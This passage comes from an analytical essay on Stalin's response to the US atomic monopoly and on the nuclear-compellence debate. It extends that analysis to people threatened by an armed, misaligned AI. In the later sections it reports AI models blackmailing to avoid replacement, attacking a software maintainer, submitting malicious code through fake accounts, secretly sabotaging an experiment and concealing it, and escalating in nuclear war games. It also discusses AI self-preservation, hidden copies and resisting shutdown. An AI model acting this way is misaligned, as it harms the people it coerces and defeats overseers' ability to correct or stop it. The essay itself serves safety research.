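Gar Alperovitz sees the most planning on the American side. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) he argued that Truman put off the quarrel over Eastern Europe until he had the bomb and then pressed harder. If so, the Americans seriously tried to use the bomb as leverage, and Soviet resistance defeated the attempt. Holloway thinks the Americans had hopes but no clear strategy, and that Stalin was determined to deny them any benefit. John Lewis Gaddis, an American historian of the Cold War, puts more weight on the Americans' own reluctance. They held back even when no enemy could have answered with atomic weapons, which he calls self-deterrence.

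Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko used American and Soviet archives for *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). According to Bischof's review of the book, *The Nuclear Age* (2010), they found Truman's early atomic diplomacy haphazard and uncoordinated. Molotov ignored Byrnes's pressure in London and kept asking for what he wanted in Eastern Europe and North Africa.

Craig and Radchenko give another reason why the Americans got so little. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with evidence of Soviet atomic spying. Once the story became public early in 1946, Truman could hardly offer to share atomic secrets with Moscow. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to the United Nations, proposed a scheme with full inspections, penalties and no Soviet veto, and Craig and Radchenko think nobody expected Stalin to accept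 it. Truman could therefore neither use the monopoly as a threat nor trade it away. But Wolfers had already concluded in February 1946 that it had little value in a trade, so the scandal may have removed less of an opportunity than it seems.

Wellerstein's book makes it harder to see Truman as a calculating atomic diplomat. In *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), Ross summarises the book's argument that Truman left nearly all decisions about the bomb to subordinates until August 1945. Truman probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base, and the bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised him. The next day, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. Wellerstein concludes that Truman may have been the most important anti-nuclear president of the twentieth century, but accepts that atomic diplomacy may have been one of several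 motives behind the bombings. Ross finds the chapters on 1945 to 1950 solid but brisker than the rest. The book weakens Alperovitz's case about Truman much more than his case about Byrnes.

Radchenko's *To Run the World* (2024) presents Stalin as a man who wanted other great powers to accept his gains as legitimate. Radchenko told Schneider in *The Soviets Bid for Global Power* that Stalin sometimes gave up power to get this acceptance. Stalin had armed a separatist rebellion in Xinjiang, in north-western China, but abandoned it in 1945 when the Chinese government accepted his other claims, including the loss of Mongolia. Radchenko now thinks the bomb may have helped to stop Stalin at Hokkaido, along with Stalin's wish to keep American cooperation. In his earlier article, he wrote that the bomb did not make Stalin back off there.

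If Radchenko is right about legitimacy, American recognition was a better bargaining tool than American bombs. The agreement of December 1945 fits this well, because Romania and Bulgaria had to add opposition ministers to their governments to gain recognition. That was a very small concession, though, so recognition was not a powerful tool either. In *Book Review Roundtable*, by Pomar, Stoner and colleagues, the political scientist Kathryn Stoner objects that Radchenko's focus on leaders and their desire for recognition leaves too little room for ideology, economics and domestic politics. But Radchenko's idea does suggest another motive for Stalin's calm. If Stalin wanted the Americans to treat him as an equal, he could not appear to be afraid of them.

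### Counting threats

Political scientists have looked for a more general answer by comparing many threats. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann did this in the article *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017), using Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each case, a government demanded a change and threatened force, either in words or by moving troops. Because several governments sometimes made a threat together, the dataset has 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

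| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| The same, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Challenger has them and target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Non-nuclear targets only, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons do not make threats more effective. They do not go as far as saying the weapons make threats less effective, because the adjusted difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could be due to chance. Their reasons resemble those Wolfers gave in 1946. A challenger usually wants something it would have to seize, such as territory, and nuclear weapons are bad at seizing things. Using them would also do the challenger severe political damage, and the issue is rarely important enough to justify that.

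Kroenig (2013), a political scientist who had just published the opposite finding, replied on a blog that Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset was untested and its results bizarre. In some tests, for example, threats worked better against nuclear-armed targets and when the challenger was militarily weaker. He also accused them of ignoring half a century of work on brinkmanship, in which a government makes a threat credible by letting a crisis become more dangerous. He argued that the side with more nuclear weapons would suffer less in a war, so it can take greater risks and will win more crises. His own tests, using an established dataset of international crises, supported this.

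Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in that dataset contain no coercive threat. The dataset counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the Americans had demanded nothing from Moscow. This is a serious weakness for anyone studying threats. Kroenig's complaint about odd results is also fair, but such results do not necessarily indicate a flaw. Weak countries, for example, may make threats only when they are likely to succeed.

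Success rates also leave out how much each government asked for. A Duck of Minerva post on the same debate gives the example of strong states demanding 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak ones demanding 30 per cent. If both succeed half the time, the strong states still gain three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear powers chose harder disputes and found that a smaller share of their demands concerned territory or leadership, 51 per cent against 72 per cent for non-nuclear states. That does not show how much they demanded in each dispute.

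Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, fault both camps for counting threats by nuclear-armed states even though few of those threats were nuclear. They find only ten real attempts at nuclear compellence since 1945, of which three plausibly worked: against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962 and against China in 1969. They leave out the Berlin blockade because any American threat there was meant to deter rather than compel. They revised the paper as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026).

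A posture like Stalin's could matter more under their theory. They expect the balance of weapons to matter a good deal when a nuclear threat comes as a surprise. When both sides have seen the danger and chosen to stay in the dispute, they expect the outcome to depend on what each learns about the other's determination during the dispute. Stalin's case was closer to the second kind, because he had known about the bomb for years and expected the Americans to exploit it. A show of calm might therefore have affected the result if the Americans had made a threat.

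The atomic monopoly adds almost no evidence to this debate. The list of threats by nuclear powers in *Standoffs* includes no American threat to the Soviet Union before 1962. Counting the monopoly as one failed threat would lower the nuclear success rate only from 10 in 49 (20.4 per cent) to 10 in 50 (20 per cent). The datasets are also of little use for studying Stalin, because they do not record whether the target looked frightened.

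### Alarm, NATO and rearmament

In a passage quoted by Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway writes that Stalin's refusal to be intimidated seems to have led to "a quicker breakdown of cooperation than Stalin might have envisaged". He also thinks Stalin's war of nerves strengthened the Western powers' belief that the Soviet Union was aggressive and that they had to form NATO and build up their armed forces to defend themselves.

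Hiding fear also hides a defensive motive. After two German invasions in his lifetime, Stalin had reasons to want friendly governments on his western border. If the Soviet Union had been visibly nervous, it might have looked like a country protecting itself, but because it seemed to fear nothing and would not compromise, it looked more like one that meant to expand. Radchenko told Schneider that Western leaders could not know whether the motive was defense or expansion, so pushing back was their safest policy, even though it added to Soviet distrust.

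But the alarm had more obvious causes than Stalin's manner. In March 1948 General Omar Bradley, the new Army chief of staff, told his colleagues that he saw no sign of the Soviet Union modifying its "aggressive efforts". Communists had just taken full control of Czechoslovakia, Finland was giving way to Soviet demands, and Italy seemed likely to elect a Communist government. The Berlin blockade followed in June. Twelve countries signed the NATO treaty in April 1949, and they would very probably have done so even if Stalin had admitted that he feared the bomb.

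The growth of the American arsenal also had technical causes, including the more efficient designs tested in the Pacific in 1948. When Truman heard the results, he said the new bombs were enough to wipe out a good part of the world. He added that if "Stalin and his boys" could see one, there would be no question of another war. The remark suggests that he thought Stalin still did not appreciate the weapon. Soviet indifference may have helped give him that impression, which would have given him a reason to build more bombs.

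American war planners also came to rely more on the bomb. In September 1948, the month Truman approved NSC 30, officers briefed him on storing bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency. The size of the Red Army was the main reason for relying on the bomb, but the Americans would have needed such plans less if they had expected to settle their disputes with Moscow. Stalin's refusal to be frightened while the American arsenal was small helped create the conditions for it to grow much larger.

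The Soviet Union was still in danger after its first atomic test. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Holloway's judgement that the test heightened American anxiety before the Soviet Union had a significant atomic force. The CIA estimated in 1950 that Moscow would have a hundred bombs during 1953 and two hundred a year or two later, perhaps enough to knock the United States out of a war. Truman had already decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. These dangers came from ending the monopoly, which Stalin would have wanted to do whatever attitude he showed in public.

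### Whether concessions would have cost more

The main reply to Holloway is that Stalin had no alternative without serious drawbacks. The Americans wanted representative governments in Eastern Europe. Radchenko told Schneider that Stalin at first hoped Communists would win elections there, and had to falsify the results when the Communists proved unpopular. Honest elections in Romania or Poland would probably have brought in governments that Moscow distrusted. Stalin may have preferred an earlier quarrel with Washington to losing the region his army had just fought across. Concessions might also have invited further demands, as Holloway's own account of Stalin's reasoning implies.

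Friendly relations might not have lasted in any case. Radchenko argues that the bomb's implicit threat made cooperation between the two powers increasingly unlikely and the Cold War practically inevitable. That is too strong, since Stalin and Truman still agreed on five peace treaties, but his argument is still a good reason not to blame the breakdown on Soviet tactics alone.

Stalin's treatment of Finland shows that he had some choice. Finland had fought beside Germany and lost, yet he let it keep its elected government as long as it respected Soviet security. He may have thought this too risky in Poland, which lay on the road to Germany, but a similar arrangement in Hungary or Czechoslovakia would have alarmed the West much less than Communist rule did.

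He could have made other concessions and lost even less. The Soviet Union did not need a trusteeship in Libya, which Radchenko thinks Stalin wanted largely for prestige, and it gained nothing by demanding bases in the Turkish Straits and territory in eastern Turkey. Onur İşçi, a Turkish scholar in the roundtable by Pomar and colleagues, agrees with Radchenko that the demands on Turkey were a great blunder, because they frightened the Turks into seeking the protection of NATO, which they joined in 1952. Stalin had first raised both claims before Hiroshima, so he could have dropped them in 1945 without looking any more afraid of the bomb.

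## Whether people threatened by an AI system could do the same

Suppose a company discovers that one of its AI systems is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The system has gained control of some armed drones and missiles and threatens to use them if anyone tries to shut it down. The people it threatens are in something like Stalin's position. They cannot match the threat immediately, they doubt the system will carry it out, and they worry about what it will demand next.

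Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two cases, so what follows is an argument by analogy. Stalin could hide his fear, had reason to think the American stockpile was small, and had an army that could reach something the Americans valued. People facing an armed AI system might have some version of each advantage.

People threatened by an AI system are in a weaker position than Stalin in one respect. In 1945 the Americans wanted Stalin to give up ground that his army already held, which would have taken compellence. The AI system's threat is meant only to stop people from shutting it down, which is deterrence and usually easier. Stalin could refuse by staying put and looking calm, but if people do nothing, the system keeps running, which is what it demanded. To refuse, they have to shut it down and find out whether it will carry out its threat. A show of indifference would be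 more useful against later demands, such as one for more computers, which people could refuse by doing nothing.

The effect of a show of calm also depends on what the system has to lose. In the bargaining model, a threat is worth making only if its chance of success is above c/(V + c), where V is the gain from a threat that works and c is the loss from one that fails. A system that people already plan to shut down loses almost nothing by trying. If V is 10 and c is 0.5, the threshold is about 5 per cent, and hardly any show of calm could push the system's estimate of its chances below that. A system that people still trust would expose itself by making a threat, and if that raises c to 20, the threshold rises to two thirds. A reputation for refusing demands would therefore do most to discourage systems that nobody yet suspects, so people would have to earn it before they knew which system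 they were dealing with.

### Threats that AI systems have made

AI systems have already put pressure on people, mostly in tests. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described simulations in which models from several developers worked as agents with access to company email. In the best-known one, a model learned from the emails that someone planned to replace it and that this person was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In its summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had tested 16 models and that it knew at the time of no such case outside tests.

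Anthropic has since trained the behaviour out of its own models, at least in that test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour to safety training that consisted mostly of chat and did not cover models acting as agents. They think the models reverted to what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 per cent.

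According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. Those scores may be weak evidence of how the models behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios much like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar settings far more often than later models.

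The first real cases involved software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared program. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an AI agent's proposed change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision.

In the second case, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.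 In the worst run it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused, according to an AISI statement quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service. AISI (2026) says the attack did no real-world harm.

Neither agent had a weapon, so these cases show only that AI systems sometimes pressure people who stand in their way. None of the results compares a frightened target with a calm one, so nobody knows whether showing fear would have made the pressure worse. The second maintainer read the code and rejected it. He did not need to look calm, because the fake accounts had nothing more to threaten him with.

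Firmness may also push a system from open pressure to secret action, because a system that expects people to refuse may decide not to warn them. Lynch and colleagues ran a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and had objected twice to an experiment. The project leader told it that the decision was final and restricted its right to post. The model reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it secretly replaced a file to make the experiment do nothing. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The researchers had deliberately searched for a scenario that would produce such failures, and in 12 runs the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested.

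### Hiding fear from a system that reads private messages

Stalin controlled his newspapers, and he could reduce his foreign minister to tears for letting foreigners think Moscow was weakening. He put his worries in secret telegrams or never wrote them down. An AI system with access to government or company networks might read the equivalent of those telegrams. It might also notice that a ministry had ordered generators, that officials were moving their families, or that share prices had dropped. With such evidence, it would have little reason to believe a prime minister's calm speech.

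A government that keeps pretending to be indifferent would also have trouble protecting its citizens. Stalin could run a huge atomic project without explaining to the public what he feared. An elected government cannot easily tell hospitals to prepare for an attack while telling everyone there is nothing to worry about.

Losing the ability to hide fear hurts frightened people but helps steady ones. If everyone looks calm, a threatener has to treat them all alike, but an AI system that could read private messages could identify the frightened people. It would threaten them more confidently and should leave the steady ones alone. People who expect such a system to read their messages would do better to decide in advance what they will refuse, and mean it, than to practise looking unconcerned.

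British politicians provided a small example of how public calm can differ from private opinion. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024 about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Each MP read three versions. In one, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In another, he explicitly threatened a nuclear attack, and in the third, an AI system would launch the attack automatically. The share of MPs willing to defy the warning was about 13 percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the vague one. A few weeks after the survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russian nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. He was talking about a different country, but anyone who had read the MPs' answers would have had some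 reason to doubt Parliament's firmness.

The survey also compared the automated threat with an explicit threat that left the decision to people. MPs were about 9 points less willing to defy the automated threat, yet they put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at almost the same level, 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, partly because nobody can reason with a computer as they might with a person. MPs may also have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

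Members of the public reacted more strongly. In a 2023 survey of 800 people, automation raised respondents' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points, and the share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording and again found that automation made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin could have been due to chance.

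In all three surveys, a human leader made the threat and a machine only carried it out, whereas a misaligned AI would do both. If the surveys are any guide, people might give in to the AI more readily than to a human they thought equally likely to attack, and that tendency would be hard to hide.

Schwartz and Horowitz also propose a defence, which they did not test. Leaders could declare publicly that they will not back down, so that backing down would embarrass them. Unlike Stalin, elected leaders can bind themselves this way, but the promise would also hold them to a refusal that turned out to be a mistake.

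### One target or many

Stalin could decide for the whole Soviet Union, whereas an AI system would face many governments, companies and individuals. Whether having many decision-makers helps or harms the people threatened depends on what the system demands.

Suppose the system wants a new computer to run on, and any of ten companies could supply one. If each is steady and has only a 10 per cent chance of yielding, the chance that at least one of them yields is

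1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The ten companies are a good target only as a group. Now suppose that the system is trying to stay on, and that any one of ten people in different places could switch it off. It needs all ten to give way. Even if each is frightened and has an 80 per cent chance of giving way, the chance that all ten do is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

These calculations assume that the targets decide independently, which people in a panic would not do. They still suggest a sensible arrangement in which any of several people can shut the system down alone, but all of them must agree before anyone gives it anything. However, one reckless person could then bring the punishment on everyone else.

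### How an AI system might read calm

An AI system may also interpret a calm opponent differently than Truman or Byrnes did. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

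Threats between the models mostly failed. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts, threats and attacks, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

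Showing calm could be dangerous for people threatened by an AI system if that system never backs down. The bargaining model assumes that a threatener who meets a refusal can drop the matter, as Byrnes could, but such a system might carry out a threat it should not have made.

The games also show that restraint can invite pressure. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and practiced it. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of these games against other models despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. This does not count against Stalin's method, since he was mild in manner but stubborn in conduct, while GPT-5.2 was mild in both.

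GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of them, Claude was well ahead near the end and thought GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking" because it had not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. Half of the twelve deadline games ended at the deadline or within two turns of it, several after a losing model gambled on nuclear weapons. This is a reason for people planning to shut down an armed system not to tell it the shutdown date.

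Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so those scenarios' storylines may explain some of the difference. The models were instructed to play national leaders, and no human took part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also points out that Payne ran every game in English. The three models are much less capable than the best ones now in use. The games are better evidence that an AI system could misread its opponent than of what any current system would do.

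### Finding out what the system controls

People would want to know how many weapons the system controls. A sensible first step would be to estimate an upper limit, as Soviet analysts could have done with American plutonium. The system can't directly control a weapon that takes no orders over any network and fires only when two officers turn keys. The limit would be the number of weapons that a computer can fire, plus those whose crews the system might deceive. The fake accounts in the AISI case are a reason to include the crews.

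Finding the true number would be harder than finding the upper limit. Engineers could compare the system's claims with computer logs, but the system may have altered the logs. In the sabotage simulation, Gemini reported a routine success to its team. Inspectors could visit each weapon and disconnect it, but the system might take this as the start of a shutdown. The system could settle the question by firing one weapon to prove its control, but the consequences would be terrible.

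Asking the system what it would do is not reliable either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the AISI report of October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack on the maintainer with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

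The investigators think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. They counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. For example, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an invented character, although many real programmers use such assistants. In August, AISI could not yet say when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

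Stalin could assume Truman knew that an attack on Moscow would have real consequences. An AI system that believes its targets are part of an exercise may not be influenced by whether they look frightened, and it might fire a weapon believing that nothing would happen.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four other models did so in 8 per cent or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, while several other models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. Denying a system like Mythos 5 access to weapons would probably achieve more than any attitude people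 showed towards it.

The low rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models, which attacked less, also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is uncertain too, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it saw were fabricated.

People do have one advantage that Stalin lacked. He could not see Truman's private doubts, but developers can often read the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without this reasoning, but add that it is unclear how to verify it, since it comes from the model under investigation.

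A wrong estimate could be costly in either direction. Let q be the chance that the system really controls the weapons, u the chance that it would use them if people refused, L the harm it would do, and C the cost of giving way. People should refuse if

q × u × L < C

With invented figures of L = 1,000, u = 0.5 and C = 50, they should refuse when q is below 10 per cent. If they underestimate q at 5 per cent when it is 20, they refuse and lose 100 on average, twice what they would lose by yielding. If they overestimate it at 20 per cent when it is 5, they yield and lose 50 to avoid an average loss of 25.

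C is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A system that stays on may gain more weapons, as the Americans did. If that doubles C to 100, people should refuse unless q is at least 20 per cent. Waiting made sense for Stalin because his scientists were building a bomb. It makes sense for people threatened by an AI system only if they use the time to disconnect weapons faster than the system can acquire them, without the system detecting it.

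### Electricity, chips, data centres and labour

A misaligned AI would depend on things that people control, and people might hold these as a counter-hostage. This would work only if the system valued them, people could still take them away after an attack, and people were willing to leave them alone if there was no attack.

| What people could withhold | When the system would feel it | What withholding it would cost people |
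|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Within minutes or days, depending on backup power | Hospitals, water pumps and heating might fail too |
| Data centres | At once, if people could reach them | The loss of other services that run there, and possibly lives nearby |
| New chips | Over months or years | Little at first, except to the industry |
| Human labour | Over days or months | Lost wages and goods, and a vast effort to organise |

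Electricity and data centres matter most in a crisis because people could cut them off quickly. Withholding chips would hurt an AI system with long-term plans but would not stop it from firing a missile today. The effect would be delayed, like that of the fuel shortage that the Harmon committee expected to weaken the Red Army some time after an atomic attack.

Labour is the least practical thing to withhold on purpose, since millions of people would have to stop work together. But the system could lose labour without anyone deciding to retaliate, because an attack on a large city might kill the engineers who run the system's power stations or repair its computers. A system that understood this would have a reason not to attack, even if it thought governments were too frightened to respond. That reason would weaken as robots took over such work.

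The last condition, that people leave the system alone if it behaves, is the biggest problem. In the earlier formula for a hostage's value, (a − b)H, H is now what the system would lose in a shutdown, a is the chance of a shutdown if it attacks, and b is the chance of one if it does not. If people intend to shut the system down whatever it does, a and b are both close to 1 and the hostage is worthless, much as Western Europe became worthless as a hostage after a general war had begun.

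People can therefore threaten the system with a shutdown or carry one out, but a shutdown they have already decided on does not restrain it. They could still deter an attack by making the peaceful outcome better for the system than the violent one. For example, they might promise to switch the system off but store it intact, and to erase it only if it attacks. If erasure is 100 units worse for the system than storage, and the chance of erasure is 90 per cent after an attack and 20 per cent otherwise, attacking leaves it 70 units worse off on average. The promise works only if the system believes it and prefers storage to erasure.

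An AI system may not care about its own survival. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the apparent self-preservation in the blackmail tests partly to the models following stories about AI. Such a model might act as if it valued survival in one setting and ignore it in another. A system might also care only about some outside goal and expect a successor to pursue it. The Americans said openly how much Western Europe mattered to them, whereas people might have to guess what an AI system values from tests it may recognise as tests.

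An AI system may also have copies. If there are ten, and people have a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A counter-hostage that seemed worth 100 is then worth about 35, because one surviving copy may be enough for the system. But a copy on a disk can do nothing without a powerful computer, so people who controlled the large data centres could still limit what it did. The system might also bluff about its copies, as Molotov did about the secret of the bomb.

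Much of the harm from cutting off power would fall on people. Carrying out Stalin's threat to Western Europe would have hurt the French and the Dutch, but a government that blacked out its own cities would hurt its own citizens. The system might therefore doubt that the government would cut the power, which lowers a. Separate power lines for data centres would make the threat more believable, because people could then cut off the system without cutting off hospitals.

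A counter-hostage can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. If the system learns that engineers will be able to cut its power next week, it has a reason to use its weapons this week, perhaps against the engineers. The Red Army had a similar effect, since its strength was one reason American planners relied on the bomb. Putting power switches in many places would reduce the danger, because no single attack could remove them all.

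### Offers and surrogate goals

People could also offer the system something, such as limited work under supervision or safe storage, if it gives up its weapons. This resembles the trade that Stimson urged on Truman in September 1945. Either side might doubt the other's promise.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a similar problem between states, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its present good behaviour would prove little, because it might act differently once it was far stronger, and its intentions might change with its leaders. The most reliable promises would be what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make the harm difficult or impossible to do later.

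They write about governments, but both problems apply to a bargain with an AI system. A system growing stronger could keep its word while weak and break it later, and retraining could change its goals. On the human side, a new government might cancel its predecessor's promise, or engineers might use the truce to retrain the system. The obvious foreclosure guarantee would be for the system to hand over its weapons, but it would then have no way to hold people to their side of the bargain.

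Offers and firmness can support each other. In the bargaining model's first example, a threat was worth +2.5 to the system if it had a 50 per cent chance of success, and −2 if it had a 20 per cent chance. Suppose people offer the system something worth 6, and it estimates a 30 per cent chance that they will keep their promise. The offer is then worth 1.8 on average, which is less than the threat with a 50 per cent chance but more than the one with a 20 per cent chance. People who look less likely to give in could therefore win the system over with a smaller offer, or with one it trusts less.

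If people improve their offer after a threat, they teach the system and others that threats work. They would do better to make the same offer to every system in advance and refuse to raise it under pressure. Even then, the system might attribute the offer to its threat, much as Byrnes attributed the Soviet concessions of late 1946 to his own firmness.

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have proposed surrogate goals as a way to make threats less harmful. An agent adopts a second goal about something unimportant and responds to threats against it exactly as it would to threats against what it truly values. For example, a government might use an AI negotiator designed to treat the deletion of a worthless file as if it were the loss of a power station. A threatener could then gain as much from a successful threat against the file as from one against the power station. If the negotiator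 refused and the threatener carried out its threat, only the file would be lost.

The negotiator has to give in to threats against the file exactly as readily as it would to threats against the power station. If it gave in more readily, it would attract more threats, and if it gave in less readily, the threatener would go back to threatening the power station. The threatener also has to believe that the negotiator has the second goal.

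People could hardly adopt a surrogate goal, because they cannot decide to fear the loss of a file as much as the loss of a city, and no armed AI system would believe that they had. The method is more plausible between two AI systems whose designers can set their goals and let the other side inspect those goals. Studied indifference is meant to make threats look less likely to succeed, whereas a surrogate goal leaves their chance of success unchanged and limits the damage when a threat fails.

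### Why deterrence between states is a different case

Most published work on AI and deterrence concerns governments threatening each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI, because rivals could sabotage such a project with cyberattacks or bomb its data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

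In their scheme, governments threaten to destroy one another's AI projects. Governments have territory and citizens to lose, can talk through embassies, and can stop their own projects before the systems become dangerous. The armed AI system makes the threats itself and already has weapons, and nobody can be sure what it wants to keep.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list takeover by a misaligned AI and preventive war to stop a rival from building powerful AI as separate catastrophic risks. Instead of racing, they recommend international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Both could make it less likely that anyone rushes to build a dangerous system, but neither is a way for people to respond to one that is already threatening them.

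Some of the practical advice carries over. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centres far from cities so that sabotage would kill fewer people, which would also make an armed system's computers easier to destroy. But the two kinds of deterrence could interfere with each other. If a rival government bombed a data centre running such a system, the system might treat the attack as the shutdown it had threatened to punish, and fire on people who had no part in the decision.
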